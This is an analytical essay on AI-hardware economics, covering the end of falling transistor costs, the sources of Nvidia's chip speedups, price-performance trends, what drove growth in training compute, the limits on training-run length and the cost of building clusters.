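*Foundry Economics in the AI Age* (Bajarin, 2026) models the cost of making transistors on large AI chips, allowing for the many faulty chips that come with very large designs. It estimates that a billion transistors cost about $5.40 at 5 nm and about $11 at A16, with a plausible range from the high single digits to the low teens. Bajarin is more confident that the cost is rising than about its exact level. If the cost had kept falling by 21% a year, as it did for decades, it would have dropped from $5.40 in 2020 to about $1.30 by 2026.

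Buyers can no longer avoid price increases by choosing older generations of chips. According to Jones, a foundry's cost per wafer falls by more than half once it has written off the equipment, though it passes on only part of the saving. In June 2026, Culpium's *TSMC Clients Handed Price Hikes Across All Advanced Nodes* reported increases of roughly 5% to 10% on generations going back to 7 nm, which dates from 2018. Culpium's sources said TSMC had seen memory makers raise their prices and wanted to do the same. Part of the current price therefore reflects strong demand and weak competition, and that part could fall even if chips become no easier to make.

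### Did the fall in cost end at 28 nm?

Many people in the industry say the cost per transistor stopped falling at the 28 nm generation, which arrived around 2011. Or-Bach, who heads the 3D-chip company MonolithIC 3D, made the claim in 2014. He later cited a 2023 talk in which Google's Milind Shah said the cost had stayed flat since 28 nm. Or-Bach has an interest in the claim because he sells an alternative to shrinking transistors, but chip makers and their customers have said similar things. Flamm quotes Samsung's director of foundry marketing as saying in 2015 that cost per transistor had gone up at 14 nm. Nvidia and AMD skipped the 20 nm generation and kept making graphics chips at 28 nm for five years.

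Intel disagreed. Holt conceded that the cost of processing a given area of silicon was rising faster than before, but said density was rising quickly enough to make up for it. In figures he showed investors in 2015, the processing cost per unit of area rose 2.5-fold between the 130 nm and 14 nm generations, while the area per transistor shrank to a twenty-fifth, so the cost per transistor fell by 89%.

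These figures conflict with the ones Intel showed in 2012, in which the cost per transistor fell by about 30% a year in the mid-2000s and by only 18% a year afterwards. In the 2015 figures, it fell by 12% to 18% a year over that whole period, and the decline then sped up at 14 nm. Flamm suspects that Intel had switched from counting the transistors on real chips to using a theoretical minimum area per transistor, which leaves out the extra space that complicated wiring needs. SemiWiki found it hard to believe that Intel's curve was so smooth, since 10 nm chips needed a lot of double patterning and 65 nm chips needed none.

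Both sides could still be partly right, because the cost of a transistor depends on how many chips a company sells. Designing an advanced chip cost under $30 million at 90 nm and $270 million at 14 nm, according to estimates that Flamm cites. A $270 million design adds $270 to the cost of each chip if the company sells a million of them, but only $2.70 if it sells 100 million. Some of the most pessimistic charts probably include design costs, while the foundries' own charts do not. Intel sold enough processors to keep its factories full and its design cost per chip low, so it could keep saving money after smaller companies had stopped.

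A simpler objection, from PC Gamer, is that if transistors were no cheaper, high-end desktop processors would cost several thousand dollars. Retail prices are a rough guide at best, because they also depend on profit margins and chip size, but they do suggest that "flat since 28 nm" is too strong for at least some products. It is safer to say that the reliable fall of 20% to 30% a year ended in the early 2010s and that costs have since followed no steady trend, with the newest generations probably more expensive per transistor.

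Companies kept moving to new generations anyway, because smaller transistors still save power and fit more onto one chip. In 2019 Eben Upton of Raspberry Pi, which makes very cheap computers, said the 28 nm generation had the lowest cost per transistor and expected that to remain true. A reader of Tom's Hardware's *Chips aren't getting cheaper to make* recalled the remark and was surprised that the company's next model used a generation with smaller transistors.

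On-chip memory reduces the gains further. Caches consist of SRAM, which typically uses six transistors to store each bit, and Or-Bach writes that SRAM cells stopped shrinking at 5 nm. If a new generation fits 1.6 times as much logic into the same area but no more SRAM, a chip that was half logic and half SRAM by area shrinks to 81% of its old size, and a wafer holds only 1.23 times as many chips. A 20% rise in the wafer price would cancel nearly all of that gain. AMD has responded by putting extra cache on a separate piece of silicon and stacking it on the processor.

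### How much shrinking remains

Density kept growing after both of these ended. Chips had 200 transistors per square millimetre in 1971, and AMD's MI300 had 150 million in 2023, according to The Economist's *AI has returned chipmaking to the heart of computer technology* (2025). That is a doubling every 2.7 years, though stacked silicon accounts for some of the MI300's density.

In late 2021, optimists thought this record was the best guide to the future. People had been announcing the end of Moore's Law for decades, and density had grown about 300-fold since those announcements became an industry joke. Under the industry's roadmap, transistors in a single layer would keep shrinking until about 2028 and reach a density of a billion per square millimetre, 20 times that of Nvidia's chips at the time. After that, manufacturers could stack transistors in layers. A hundred layers would put roughly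 100 trillion transistors in a block 30 millimetres across and 4 millimetres thick.

Critics replied that transistor counts had become the wrong thing to measure, because power already limited AI chips. They argued that if density doubles and energy efficiency doesn't, the extra transistors only add to the dark silicon, the part of a chip that has to stay off to keep within the power limit. One critic gave a 65% chance that chips would do ten times as many operations per joule by 2028, and only a 10% chance of a hundredfold gain. Most of the tenfold gain would come from circuits for low-precision arithmetic, and only a factor of two from better transistors.

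Top-end chips run well past their most efficient speed, so a designer with more transistors can run all of them more slowly, at a lower voltage, and get more work from each watt. This gain is limited because voltage can't go much below half a volt without a severe loss of speed. It also requires buying more silicon for each operation, which is much less attractive now that transistors no longer get cheaper every year.

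Since then the critics have been right that power matters, but it has not held AI chips back as they expected. One of them doubted that Nvidia could sell a consumer graphics card that drew 3 kilowatts. Data centres now provide almost that much for each Rubin chip, and their owners pay for it. The efficiency forecast runs until 2028, but a tenfold gain by then looks unlikely unless operations on numbers shorter than 16 bits count towards it. Nvidia's A100, its leading data-centre chip in 2021, performed at most about 1.25 trillion 16-bit operations per second per watt, and a whole Rubin site performs 1.6 trillion with cooling and networking included.

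In 2023, Constantin expected transistors to keep shrinking for less than a decade, for two reasons. One estimate put the shortest workable gate in silicon at 4 to 5 nanometres, because random heat would switch a transistor with a shorter gate on and off. The chair of the industry's roadmap also expected the method of printing circuits with light to reach its limit around 2029. TSMC is now making 2 nm chips in volume and told customers in April 2026 that it plans two further generations, A13 and A12, for 2029. Both are variants of the earlier A14, so they may bring only small gains in density.

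Constantin's warning about memory has proved less accurate. Over 20 years, peak computing speed had grown 90,000-fold, while the rate at which chips could fetch data from main memory had grown only 30-fold. Constantin calculated that if this rate became the limit, training compute could grow only threefold by 2030, a world that "looks like getting GPT-5 in 2040". OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. The essay presented this as one of several scenarios and mentioned that better memory could avoid this limit. But it gave too little weight to the fact that each additional chip comes with its own memory, so total memory speed grows with the number of chips.

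Once transistors can no longer be made smaller, the most likely next step is to stack them, which Intel (2023) has demonstrated. Stacking would keep density growing, but it saves less power than shrinking. Shrinking reduces capacitance, which saves energy even at a fixed voltage. Adding a second layer of identical transistors saves energy only where it shortens the wires between them. If both layers run at full speed, the chip produces nearly twice the heat in the same area, and the lower layer is harder to cool.

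## What still improves in each generation of AI chips

AI chips have become much faster since the early 2010s, but smaller transistors explain little of the gain. In *Hardware for Deep Learning*, Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally (2023), broke down a decade of progress by cause. He compared Nvidia's 2012 K20X, which peaks at 3.94 trillion operations per second, with its 2022 H100, which peaks at 4,000 trillion. In a later talk, *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series*, Dally (2026) extended the comparison to Blackwell, the next generation, and put the total gain at 5,000-fold.

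| Cause | K20X to H100 | Share of growth | K20X to Blackwell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter numbers | 16× | 40% | 32× |
| Instructions that do more arithmetic | 12.5× | 37% | about 13× |
| Smaller transistors | 2.5× | 13% | 3× |
| Skipping zeros | 2× | 10% | 2× |
| A second piece of silicon | | | 2× |
| Total | 1,000× | 100% | 5,000× |

The shares come from logarithms, as in the earlier comparison of Google's systems. Dally gave no figure for instructions in the Blackwell column, so the 13 is 5,000 divided by the other factors.

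Dally's figures are for inference, which means running a finished model, and they rate each chip's speed using the shortest numbers it handles well. Training speed has improved less. A developer who trains with 16-bit numbers and can't skip zeros gets about 1,000 trillion operations per second from an H100, roughly 250 times the K20X's speed.

The factor for smaller transistors measures performance per watt. Dally found a threefold gain between the 28 nm and 4 nm manufacturing generations, although their names suggest a sevenfold one. He remarked that the names are "a little bit made up", since the spacing of the wires shrank by a factor of slightly less than three. The list has no entry for power, although an H100 draws 700 watts and its predecessor, the A100, drew 400. The H100 is 3.2 times as fast as the A100 on Dally's chart but only 1.8 times as fast per watt, so the other factors must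 include some speed that came from using more electricity.

### Instructions that do more arithmetic

Before a processor can multiply two numbers, it has to fetch an instruction, decode it and fetch the numbers. On a graphics chip, these steps use about 30 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), according to Dally's figures for an older manufacturing process. Multiplying two 16-bit numbers and adding the result to a third takes 1.5 picojoules, so the preparation uses 95% of the energy.

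In 2017, Nvidia's V100 introduced an instruction that multiplies two 4 by 4 matrices and adds the result to another matrix. That is 64 multiplications and 64 additions, which together take 110 picojoules, while the preparation still takes about 30. The energy per operation before and after is therefore

(30 + 1.5) ÷ 2 ≈ 15.8 picojoules

(30 + 110) ÷ 128 ≈ 1.1 picojoules

This is a 14-fold saving, close to Dally's 12.5. Designers can turn the saving into speed on a chip that has reached its power limit. Nvidia calls the circuits that carry out these instructions "tensor cores".

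According to Dally's 2026 talk, preparation now adds about 11% to the energy used for arithmetic, so eliminating preparation would save only about a tenth of their combined energy.

### Shorter numbers

The K20X worked mainly with 32-bit numbers because Nvidia had designed it for graphics and scientific computing. AI models turned out to need much less precision. To multiply two numbers, a circuit combines every bit of one with every bit of the other, as in long multiplication, so halving the number of bits cuts the work to about a quarter. Measurements on Dally's slides fit this rule well for whole numbers, where a 32-bit multiplication takes 3.1 picojoules and an 8-bit one takes 0.2. The energy saving is slightly smaller for floating-point numbers, where going from 32 to 16 bits cuts the energy from 3.7 to 1.1 picojoules and the circuit's area to just over a fifth. Shorter numbers also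 use less memory and take less energy to move.

The difficulty is accuracy, because a 4-bit number can take only 16 values. Nvidia's 4-bit format uses two methods to make the most of them:

- Every group of 16 numbers shares an 8-bit scale factor, which stretches the 16 available values to fit that group. The factor adds half a bit per number, so the format really uses 4.5 bits.
- The range leaves out extreme values. Suppose nearly all of a model's numbers lie between −0.2 and 0.2, but a few reach 0.8. Covering the full range would put the 16 values about 0.11 apart. Treating everything beyond 0.2 as 0.2 reduces the gaps to about 0.03, at the cost of large errors in a few numbers.

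Dally says a well-chosen cut-off makes four bits almost as accurate as six. But training usually needs more precision than inference, so developers have been slower to use the shortest formats for training.

Designers have halved the length of the numbers three times, from 32 bits to 4, and can halve it only twice more before reaching a single bit. The returns also seem to be falling. Dally described the move from 8 to 4 bits as worth "almost 4x", but his total only doubles, from 16 to 32. He expects future formats to use well under four bits and mentions that clever coding can store some data in less than one bit per symbol. Such coding would save memory and data movement, but a chip would still have to decode the numbers before multiplying them.

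### Skipped zeros and larger packages

Many of the numbers in a trained model are so close to zero that developers can delete them with little loss of accuracy. Dally and a colleague showed this in 2015, but it took several more years to make chips benefit, because scattered zeros disrupt the regular flow of data through the circuits. In every generation since the A100, Nvidia has solved this by requiring at least two zeros in every group of four numbers. The developer removes the smallest two in each group, trains the model a little more to recover accuracy, and stores only the remaining numbers and their positions, so the chip does half as many multiplications.

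Since this method starts with a trained model, it doesn't speed up the original training. For inference, keeping one of every four numbers instead of two would double the speed again, if the model still worked well.

The newest source of speed is more silicon. Chip-printing machines can expose only a little over 800 square millimetres at a time, and the A100 and H100 were already close to that limit. Blackwell joins two pieces of silicon, each about that size, in one package, which Nvidia counts as one chip. "We kind of cheated a little bit," Dally said of including this in the 5,000-fold gain. Adding silicon has no natural limit, unlike shortening numbers, but the manufacturer has to make every extra piece, and each one needs power.

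Dally still sees room for "a bunch of doublings" in chip design, but expects less and less from manufacturing. One of his charts suggests that those doublings won't come from more efficient arithmetic alone. In an experimental Nvidia chip for AI, arithmetic used 47% of the energy and moving data used most of the rest. Even if the arithmetic had used no energy, the chip would have been only 1.9 times as efficient.

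### Speed per chip and speed per dollar

A newer chip is usually faster than the one it replaces, but it also contains more silicon, costs more and uses more electricity. The table compares Nvidia's recent generations, excluding any gain from skipping zeros. GB200 and GB300 are both Blackwell chips.

| | A100 | H100 | GB200 | GB300 | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pieces of silicon of about 800 mm² | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
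| 16-bit speed, petaFLOP/s | 0.3 | 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 8-bit speed, petaFLOP/s | 0.6 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 17.5 |
| Approximate price in 2025 dollars | $12,500 | $26,000 | $37,000 | $42,000 | |
| Performance per dollar (H100 = 1) | 0.65 | 1.00 | 1.76 | 2.33 | |

The last row and the H100's price come from Epoch AI. The other prices are derived from Epoch AI's figures and each chip's rated speed. Epoch AI's price data end in 2025, before Rubin.

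A GB300 is 2.5 times as fast as an H100 on 8-bit numbers, but it has two pieces of silicon, each only 1.25 times as fast as the H100's single piece. Rubin's gain per piece was larger. It also has two pieces, and it is 3.5 times as fast as the GB300 on 8-bit numbers, though only 1.6 times as fast on 16-bit numbers.

Higher prices also offset much of the gain. The H100 cost about $30,000 when it was new, in early 2023. It was more than three times as fast as an A100 but offered only 27% more performance per dollar.

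The GB300's score of 2.33 depends on its 4-bit speed, which Nvidia rates at 15 petaFLOP/s. For a developer who trains with 8-bit numbers, it offers 2.5 times the speed of an H100 for 1.6 times the price, or about 1.55 times the performance per dollar, which is slightly less than the GB200 offers. IFP, a think tank in Washington, similarly estimates that chips of the H100's generation have about 70% of Blackwell's price-performance for training, which makes Blackwell about 1.4 times as good. IFP also argues that speed per chip matters little for strategy when a buyer can connect more chips to compensate.

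### How fast price-performance improves

Epoch AI's study of AI chip prices measures what the average dollar bought, so a chip that sells in large numbers counts for more than one that few people buy. It covers 24 chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon, Huawei and Cambricon. For each quarter from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, the calculation is

performance per dollar = total performance of all chips sold ÷ total price of all chips sold

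Performance here means peak operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. An H100 scores 16,000 trillion whether it does 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second or 2,000 trillion 8-bit ones. Halving the number of bits therefore counts as progress only if speed more than doubles. Epoch AI's measure is much stricter than Dally's count, and puts the H100 at about 130 times the speed of the K20X instead of 1,000 times.

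After adjusting for inflation, the average dollar bought 560 billion bit-operations per second in early 2023 and about 1.4 trillion in late 2025. A trend fitted to all twelve quarters gives growth of 49% a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. Using only the first and last quarters gives about 40%, because the quarterly figures fluctuate and the estimate depends on how growth is calculated.

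Performance per dollar has grown unevenly. It rose by only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, when most spending went to the H100 and similar chips. It then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Blackwell, which accounted for 79% of spending by the end of 2025. The twelve quarters of data include only one such change of generation, so the trend is a weak guide to the next few years.

Some of the growth also came from a change in which chips people bought. At the end of 2024, about a tenth of spending went on the H20, a slower chip that Nvidia made for China to comply with American export rules. The H20 offers about a third of the H100's performance per dollar, and without it, average performance per dollar that quarter would have been 9% higher. Sales of the H20 had stopped by the end of 2025, which raised the average without any advance in technology.

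Comparisons between companies are less reliable than the trend. Google's TPU v6e scores 5.88, two and a half times the GB300's score, but Epoch AI prices Google's and Amazon's chips at what the two companies pay their manufacturing partners, while Nvidia's prices include its profit margin. Google does get computing this cheaply for its own use, but an outside customer would lose the advantage if Google charged two and a half times its cost.

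In older estimates, price-performance grows about 1.4-fold a year. These estimates mostly measure speed in one number format, as in Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025), which counts only 32-bit performance. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* likewise found that speed in a fixed format doubled every 2.3 years, and treated the roughly tenfold gain from 16-bit matrix circuits separately. The new estimate may be consistent with the older ones, since its confidence interval includes 1.4.

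The treatment of 4-bit numbers could account for most of the difference. Epoch AI found a 37-fold gain per dollar between the P100 of 2016 and the GB300, or 49% a year over nine years. On its 8-bit speed alone, the GB300 would score a third lower, so the gain would be about 25-fold, or roughly 43% a year. A forecast for training should probably use the lower rate until developers routinely train with 4-bit numbers.

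### Peak speed and delivered speed

These figures use peak speed, which a chip reaches only if its arithmetic circuits never wait for data. An H100 can do about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second, while its memory supplies 3.4 trillion bytes a second. To keep the circuits busy, a program must do about 290 operations for every byte it loads.

Large matrices make this possible. Multiplying two *n*-by-*n* matrices takes about 2*n*³ operations. The chip reads two matrices and writes one, moving 6*n*² bytes at two bytes per number, so it does about *n*/3 operations per byte. With *n* = 4,096, that is almost 1,400, well above what the H100 needs to reach its peak speed. With *n* = 300, it is about 100, and memory bandwidth limits the chip to about a third of its peak. Training can use large matrices because it processes thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words) at once.

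Inference is much harder to run efficiently. A model writes one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to read all the model's active parameters, using each for one multiplication and one addition. At 16 bits per parameter, that is one operation per byte read, which limits an H100 to about 0.3% of its peak speed. Serving many users together helps because the chip then reads the parameters once for all of them. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) reports test results in which a system of Rubin chips produced 804 tokens a second with five requests at a time and 48,929 with 1,536, although each user's output slowed from 161 tokens a second to 32.

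Memory bandwidth has grown more slowly than arithmetic speed. According to Wing's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, the speed of low-precision arithmetic rose at least 56-fold from the A100 to Rubin, while memory bandwidth rose 11-fold. A program now needs about five times as many operations per byte of memory traffic to reach the chip's peak arithmetic speed.

Links between chips can also limit performance, since the largest models don't fit on one chip. *Inference Performance Index* (Li, 2026), published by Epoch AI in November 2026, rates chips on memory and communication as well as arithmetic. Nexithon Technologies reports that the index gives a GB300 about 25 times the capacity of an H100 for running AI agents (systems that work through long tasks in many steps), compared with 2.5 times the 8-bit speed. Fast links account for some of the difference. Blackwell chips connected in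 groups of 72 have about 1.9 times the capacity per chip of nearly identical ones in groups of eight.

Peak speed can also understate progress when older chips fell far short of their own peak. *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year* (Li, 2026) found that the world's capacity to run agents had grown much faster than its 8-bit computing capacity, which grew 2.6-fold. But some of the gain per chip comes from newer chips using more power. In a benchmark described in Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper*, a GB300 ran 41 times as many agents as an H200, a version of the H100 with more memory, but 24 times as many per megawatt.

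These inference results don't carry over directly to training, where the large matrices already keep the circuits much busier. Better software can still speed up training, though. Dally's slides show that software improvements alone made A100s up to 2.5 times as fast on standard training tests within two and a half years. Such gains are nearly free for someone who already owns the chips, but they can't continue indefinitely because the chip's peak speed stays the same.

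## How much of the growth in training compute came from more chips and longer runs

Until about 2010, better hardware was enough to explain the growth of training compute. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, estimated the compute of more than 120 milestone AI systems from 1952 to 2022. Before 2010 it rose from about 3 × 10⁴ to 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, doubling roughly every 20 months. That is slightly faster than Moore's two-year doubling, but no faster than processors improved in the decades when transistors were also speeding up. A research group could have kept up by replacing its computer every few years with a new one at the same price. (Only 19 of the systems date from before 2010, so the true doubling time could be anywhere from 17 to 29 months.)

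After 2010 the doubling time of training compute fell to about six months, or roughly fourfold growth a year. Hardware improvement did not speed up to match, and the cost of a transistor would soon stop falling at its old pace. Most of the additional growth had to come from something other than faster or cheaper chips.

The estimated growth rate depends on which models are included. OpenAI estimated a doubling time of three and a half months from only 15 systems. Another researcher found a doubling time of more than two years between 2018 and 2020, because OpenAI's GPT-3 used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 Go-playing system. Sevilla and colleagues explain the disagreement by separating out a few very large corporate systems, starting with the first AlphaGo in late 2015. These used at least a hundred times as much compute as other systems of their time, so a small sample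 that mixes the two groups can give a misleading trend.

In 2024, with three times as much data, Epoch AI looked at models that were among the ten largest when they came out. Their training compute grew 6.9 times a year from 2010 to mid-2020, but growth slowed around 2018 to about 4.2 times a year. It may have slowed because early developers could scale up on existing computers, while runs above about 10²² FLOP needed large purpose-built clusters. The compute used to train language models grew faster for a while because they started out small. They caught up with the largest AI models around 2020, and compute for the largest language models has since grown about 5 times a year. This is why some sources say training compute grows 4 times a year and others say 5.

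Comparing two individual models gives a similar growth rate. GPT-3 used about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP in May 2020. xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the largest training run with a public estimate, according to Epoch AI. That is a 1,600-fold increase in just over five years, or a factor of 4.2 a year.

The largest models are not always the best. OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most leading models used less than three times its compute, whereas growth of 5 times a year would have multiplied it by 56. Developers had found they could improve models more cheaply in post-training, the stage after the main training on text. The estimates also cover only the final training run. OpenAI's spending on research computing, which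 includes experiments, rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

### More chips, longer runs and faster chips

The September 2025 version of Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* ranks larger clusters as the main cause of growth in training compute since 2018, followed by longer runs and faster chips. Epoch AI based this ranking on 63 models from 2018 onwards that were among the ten largest at their release, excluding fine-tuned versions of earlier models. It fitted an exponential trend to each cause, then repeated the fits on 500 random resamples of the models to see how much the results varied.

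| | Growth per year | 10th to 90th percentile | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69× | 1.50 to 1.91 | 41% |
| Length of the run | 1.53× | 1.37 to 1.71 | 33% |
| Peak speed per chip | 1.41× | 1.36 to 1.48 | 27% |
| Training compute | 4.17× | 3.74 to 4.62 | |

The shares come from logarithms, as before. For the number of chips, the calculation is

ln 1.69 ÷ (ln 1.69 + ln 1.53 + ln 1.41) = 0.525 ÷ 1.294 ≈ 41%

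More chips and longer runs both increase chip-hours, which grew by a factor of about 2.6 a year and account for nearly three quarters of the growth in training compute. Even if we take the low end of the range for chips and time and the high end for speed, chip-hours still account for 65%.

Faster chips alone would have multiplied training compute by 11 over seven years. At the rates in the table, faster chips, more chips and longer runs together multiply it by about 8,600.

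The three rates multiply to 3.65 times a year, below the direct estimate of 4.17, because developers disclose different details about different models and each trend is therefore estimated from a different set of models. For the models with all three figures, the product grew 4.27 times a year, which is statistically indistinguishable from the direct estimate.

Utilisation could be a fourth cause. It grew by a factor of about 1.1 a year among the 22 models with an estimate, which would account for 7% of the growth in training compute. The 90% interval runs from 1.0 to 1.2, so utilisation may not have improved at all, and Epoch AI left it out.

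The smooth trend for speed per chip is a simplification, since developers get faster chips in steps, when a new generation comes out. Epoch AI tried a model with steps and got about the same yearly growth. Starting the analysis in 2017 raises the growth in speed per chip to 1.6 times a year, and using only the five largest models at any time raises the share of compute growth that came from more chips to 48%.

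According to Rahman's *AI training cluster sizes increased by more than 20x since 2016*, Google used 800 graphics chips in 2016 to train NASv3, a system that designs neural networks, and Meta used 16,384 H100s in 2024 to train Llama 3.1 405B. The number of chips grew by a factor of 1.46 a year between these two runs, slower than the trend. This comparison probably understates growth in the largest training runs, because Google trained Gemini Ultra on even more chips but didn't publish the exact number.

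### How much of the growth developers paid for

Faster chips account for 27% of the growth, but part of that gain came with a higher price per chip. To estimate how much this matters, we can use *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), which studied 57 machines that ranked among the world's ten fastest AI supercomputers when they started up, between 2019 and early 2025. The number of chips and the speed per chip each grew by a factor of 1.6 a year, while the cost of the hardware grew by a factor of 1.9 a year after inflation.

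The cost per chip, including its share of the network and other equipment, grew by a factor of about 1.2 a year (1.9 divided by 1.6). Chips became 1.6 times as fast each year, but a dollar bought only about 1.3 times as much speed. Measured in logarithms, more than a third of the gain in speed per chip came from spending more on each one.

Their data also roughly confirm the overall growth rate. Measured in whichever number format is fastest, the leading company-owned supercomputers became 3.0 times as fast each year. By Pilz and colleagues' figures, the largest runs also became 1.4 times as long each year, which together implies that training compute grew 4.2 times a year. This check isn't fully independent, because the run-length figure comes from Epoch AI's data and several of the researchers work there.

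Dividing the growth in compute by the growth in cost gives the free part more directly. With Epoch AI's November 2026 figures for frontier language models, 5 times a year for compute and 3.5 for cost, the result is

5 ÷ 3.5 ≈ 1.43

Each year, the same money buys about 1.4 times as much training compute as the year before. On a logarithmic scale, cheaper computing accounts for 22% of the growth in compute and higher spending for 78%. The 1.4 figure is uncertain because Epoch AI's 90% interval for annual growth in compute runs from 4 to 6 times. If costs rise 3.5 times a year, the same money could buy anywhere from 1.14 to 1.71 times as much compute each year.

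The 27% for faster chips is close to the 22% for cheaper computing, but they measure slightly different things. If a new chip is twice as fast and costs twice as much, the 27% calculation counts it as better hardware and the 22% calculation counts it as higher spending. The 22% also includes better utilisation, because a developer who wastes less of a chip's time gets more compute for the same money. The 27% covers all kinds of large AI models since 2018, while the 22% covers only language models since 2020.

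An older cost estimate implies that cheaper computing contributed more. Epoch AI found that the cost of the final training run had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016. Compute grew by a factor of 4.17 a year, which leaves a factor of 1.74 a year, or 39% of the growth, for cheaper computing. This is probably too high, because price-performance has grown by a factor of only about 1.4 a year. The upper end of the estimate's interval is 3.1, which would leave a more believable 1.35.

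The older estimate covers energy and amortised cost, so longer runs raise training costs even if the developer buys no new machines. Pilz and colleagues use this to explain why training costs grew 2.4 times a year while the price of the leading supercomputers grew 1.9 times. They also mention the rising cost of research staff, but the 2.4 figure excludes staff. Longer runs are enough to explain the gap, since growth of 1.9 times in price and 1.4 times in run length would together raise costs about 2.7 times a year.

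A longer run keeps the chips from other work, but it is still easier to arrange than a bigger cluster.

### Why runs cannot keep getting longer

If a training run is long enough, a competitor can start later with better chips and still finish first. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, used this idea to estimate how long a run can usefully be. Suppose a developer has a fixed budget and wants as much compute as possible by a deadline *T*. Price-performance grows at a continuous rate *g*, so hardware that the developer buys at time *S* and uses until the deadline provides

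compute per dollar = *H*₀ × e^(*gS*) × (*T* − *S*)

where *H*₀ is the yearly compute per dollar of hardware bought at time zero. Waiting makes the hardware better but leaves less time to use it. The two effects balance when the length of the run is

*L* = *T* − *S* = 1 ÷ *g*

Their estimate of *g* was 0.281, or growth of 1.32 times a year, which makes the best length for a training run 3.6 years. A five-year run is too long, because a developer who waits a year gets four years on hardware that is 1.32 times as good, equivalent to 5.3 years on the old hardware. Waiting a year doesn't help with a three-year run, because the remaining two years on the better hardware are equivalent to only 2.6 years on the old hardware.

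Better algorithms and growing budgets are also reasons to wait, and their growth rates add to *g*:

| What improves while the developer waits | Best length of run |
|---|---|
| Hardware | 3.6 years |
| Hardware and algorithms | 1.2 years |
| Hardware and budget | 9.1 months |
| Hardware, algorithms and budget | 6.5 months |
| All three, with new chips added during the run | 10.2 months |

The last row dates from May 2026. A developer who can add chips during a run has less reason to wait for a bigger budget, but usually can't change the training method as easily once the run has started.

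In a later update, Epoch AI left budgets out for this reason and used newer estimates, in which algorithms become 3 times as efficient each year and price-performance grows 1.35 times:

*L* = 1 ÷ (ln 3 + ln 1.35) ≈ 0.72 years, or 8.6 months

The uncertainty in the two growth rates gives a range of 6 to 14 months. The training time of the largest language models has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. At that pace it would reach the limit around May 2027, with a range of August 2025 to September 2029.

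In 2023, one critic compared the original argument with data on 95 training runs and found little sign that developers choose the length of a run this way. On average, developers used chips that were two and a half years old, which gave them about half the performance per dollar of the best available. Those who trained for longer did not use worse hardware than others in the same year, though they would have if they had given up better chips for more time. Researchers connected with EleutherAI, a group that trains open models, said they hardly thought about delaying a run to get better hardware. New chips come out only every year or two, so waiting a few months often gains nothing.

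The calculation also counts the full price of the chips as a cost of one run, although the owner can keep using them afterwards. If developers could rent any number of chips for any length of time, they would do best to wait until the last moment and rent an enormous number.

These objections convincingly criticize how the argument describes developers' decisions, but they weaken the limit itself less. The longest run in the critic's data lasted six months, which exceeded only the strictest version of the limit, and the critic still considered most of the estimates plausible as upper bounds. In the updated calculation, algorithms contribute almost four fifths of the total rate, so the irregular arrival of new chips makes little difference. The speed of algorithmic improvement matters much more. If algorithms improved by a factor of 2 a year instead of 3, the limit would rise to 12 months,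 and at a factor of 6 it would fall to less than 6 months.

Under the formula, the penalty for overshooting is also small. A run 50% longer than the best length still gets 91% of the maximum, and one twice as long gets 74%. Developers could therefore go somewhat past nine months if they had good reason. But they lose customers and attention while a model is still in training, so they will probably stop earlier than the formula implies.

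### The growth that would remain

If runs stopped getting longer and nothing else changed, dividing the growth in compute by the growth in run length would give the new rate:

| | Growth per year so far | Without longer runs | Growth over five years, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier models since 2018 | 4.17× | 2.7× | 1,260× and 150× |
| Frontier language models since 2020 | 5× | 3.6× | 3,100× and 580× |

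In the first row, run length grows by a factor of 1.53 a year, and in the second by 1.4. If runs stopped getting longer, the doubling time of training compute would increase from about six months to eight in the first case, and from five months to six and a half in the second. Training compute would still grow much faster than Moore's Law, but after five years it would be only 12% to 19% of what it would have been on the old trend.

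If training runs stopped getting longer, developers could keep to the trend since 2018 by adding chips faster. The number of chips in a run would have to grow about 2.6-fold a year instead of 1.7-fold. This would take the same number of chip-hours as longer runs, and so have the same amortised cost, but developers would need many more chips working at once.

Some of those chips already exist. Between 2019 and 2025, according to Pilz and colleagues, the largest company-owned supercomputers were consistently about ten times as fast as the largest training runs required. If runs stopped getting longer, using all of that capacity for a single run could make up for the lost growth for about five years, at the rate runs have lengthened since 2018. Much of the capacity is probably already used for experiments and running finished models, so a developer who moved it to training would have to cut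 back on other work or buy more chips.

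## What it costs to make and buy more hardware

A developer who buys more chips also has to pay for servers to hold them, a network to connect them, and a building with power and cooling. Almost all of these costs rise in proportion to the number of chips when one developer expands, but they may rise faster when the whole industry does, because only a few factories can make the parts.

### The bill for a one-gigawatt site

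*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated the cost of training 41 large models released between late 2015 and the end of 2023. It scaled up the price of each chip to include the server and the network. Nvidia's servers cost about 1.64 times as much as the chips inside them, and the network between servers multiplied the total by another 1.23, so a $30,000 chip cost about $60,000 once it was part of a cluster. On average, chips accounted for 44% of the cost of a run's hardware and energy, the rest of the servers for 29%, the network for 17% and electricity for 9%.

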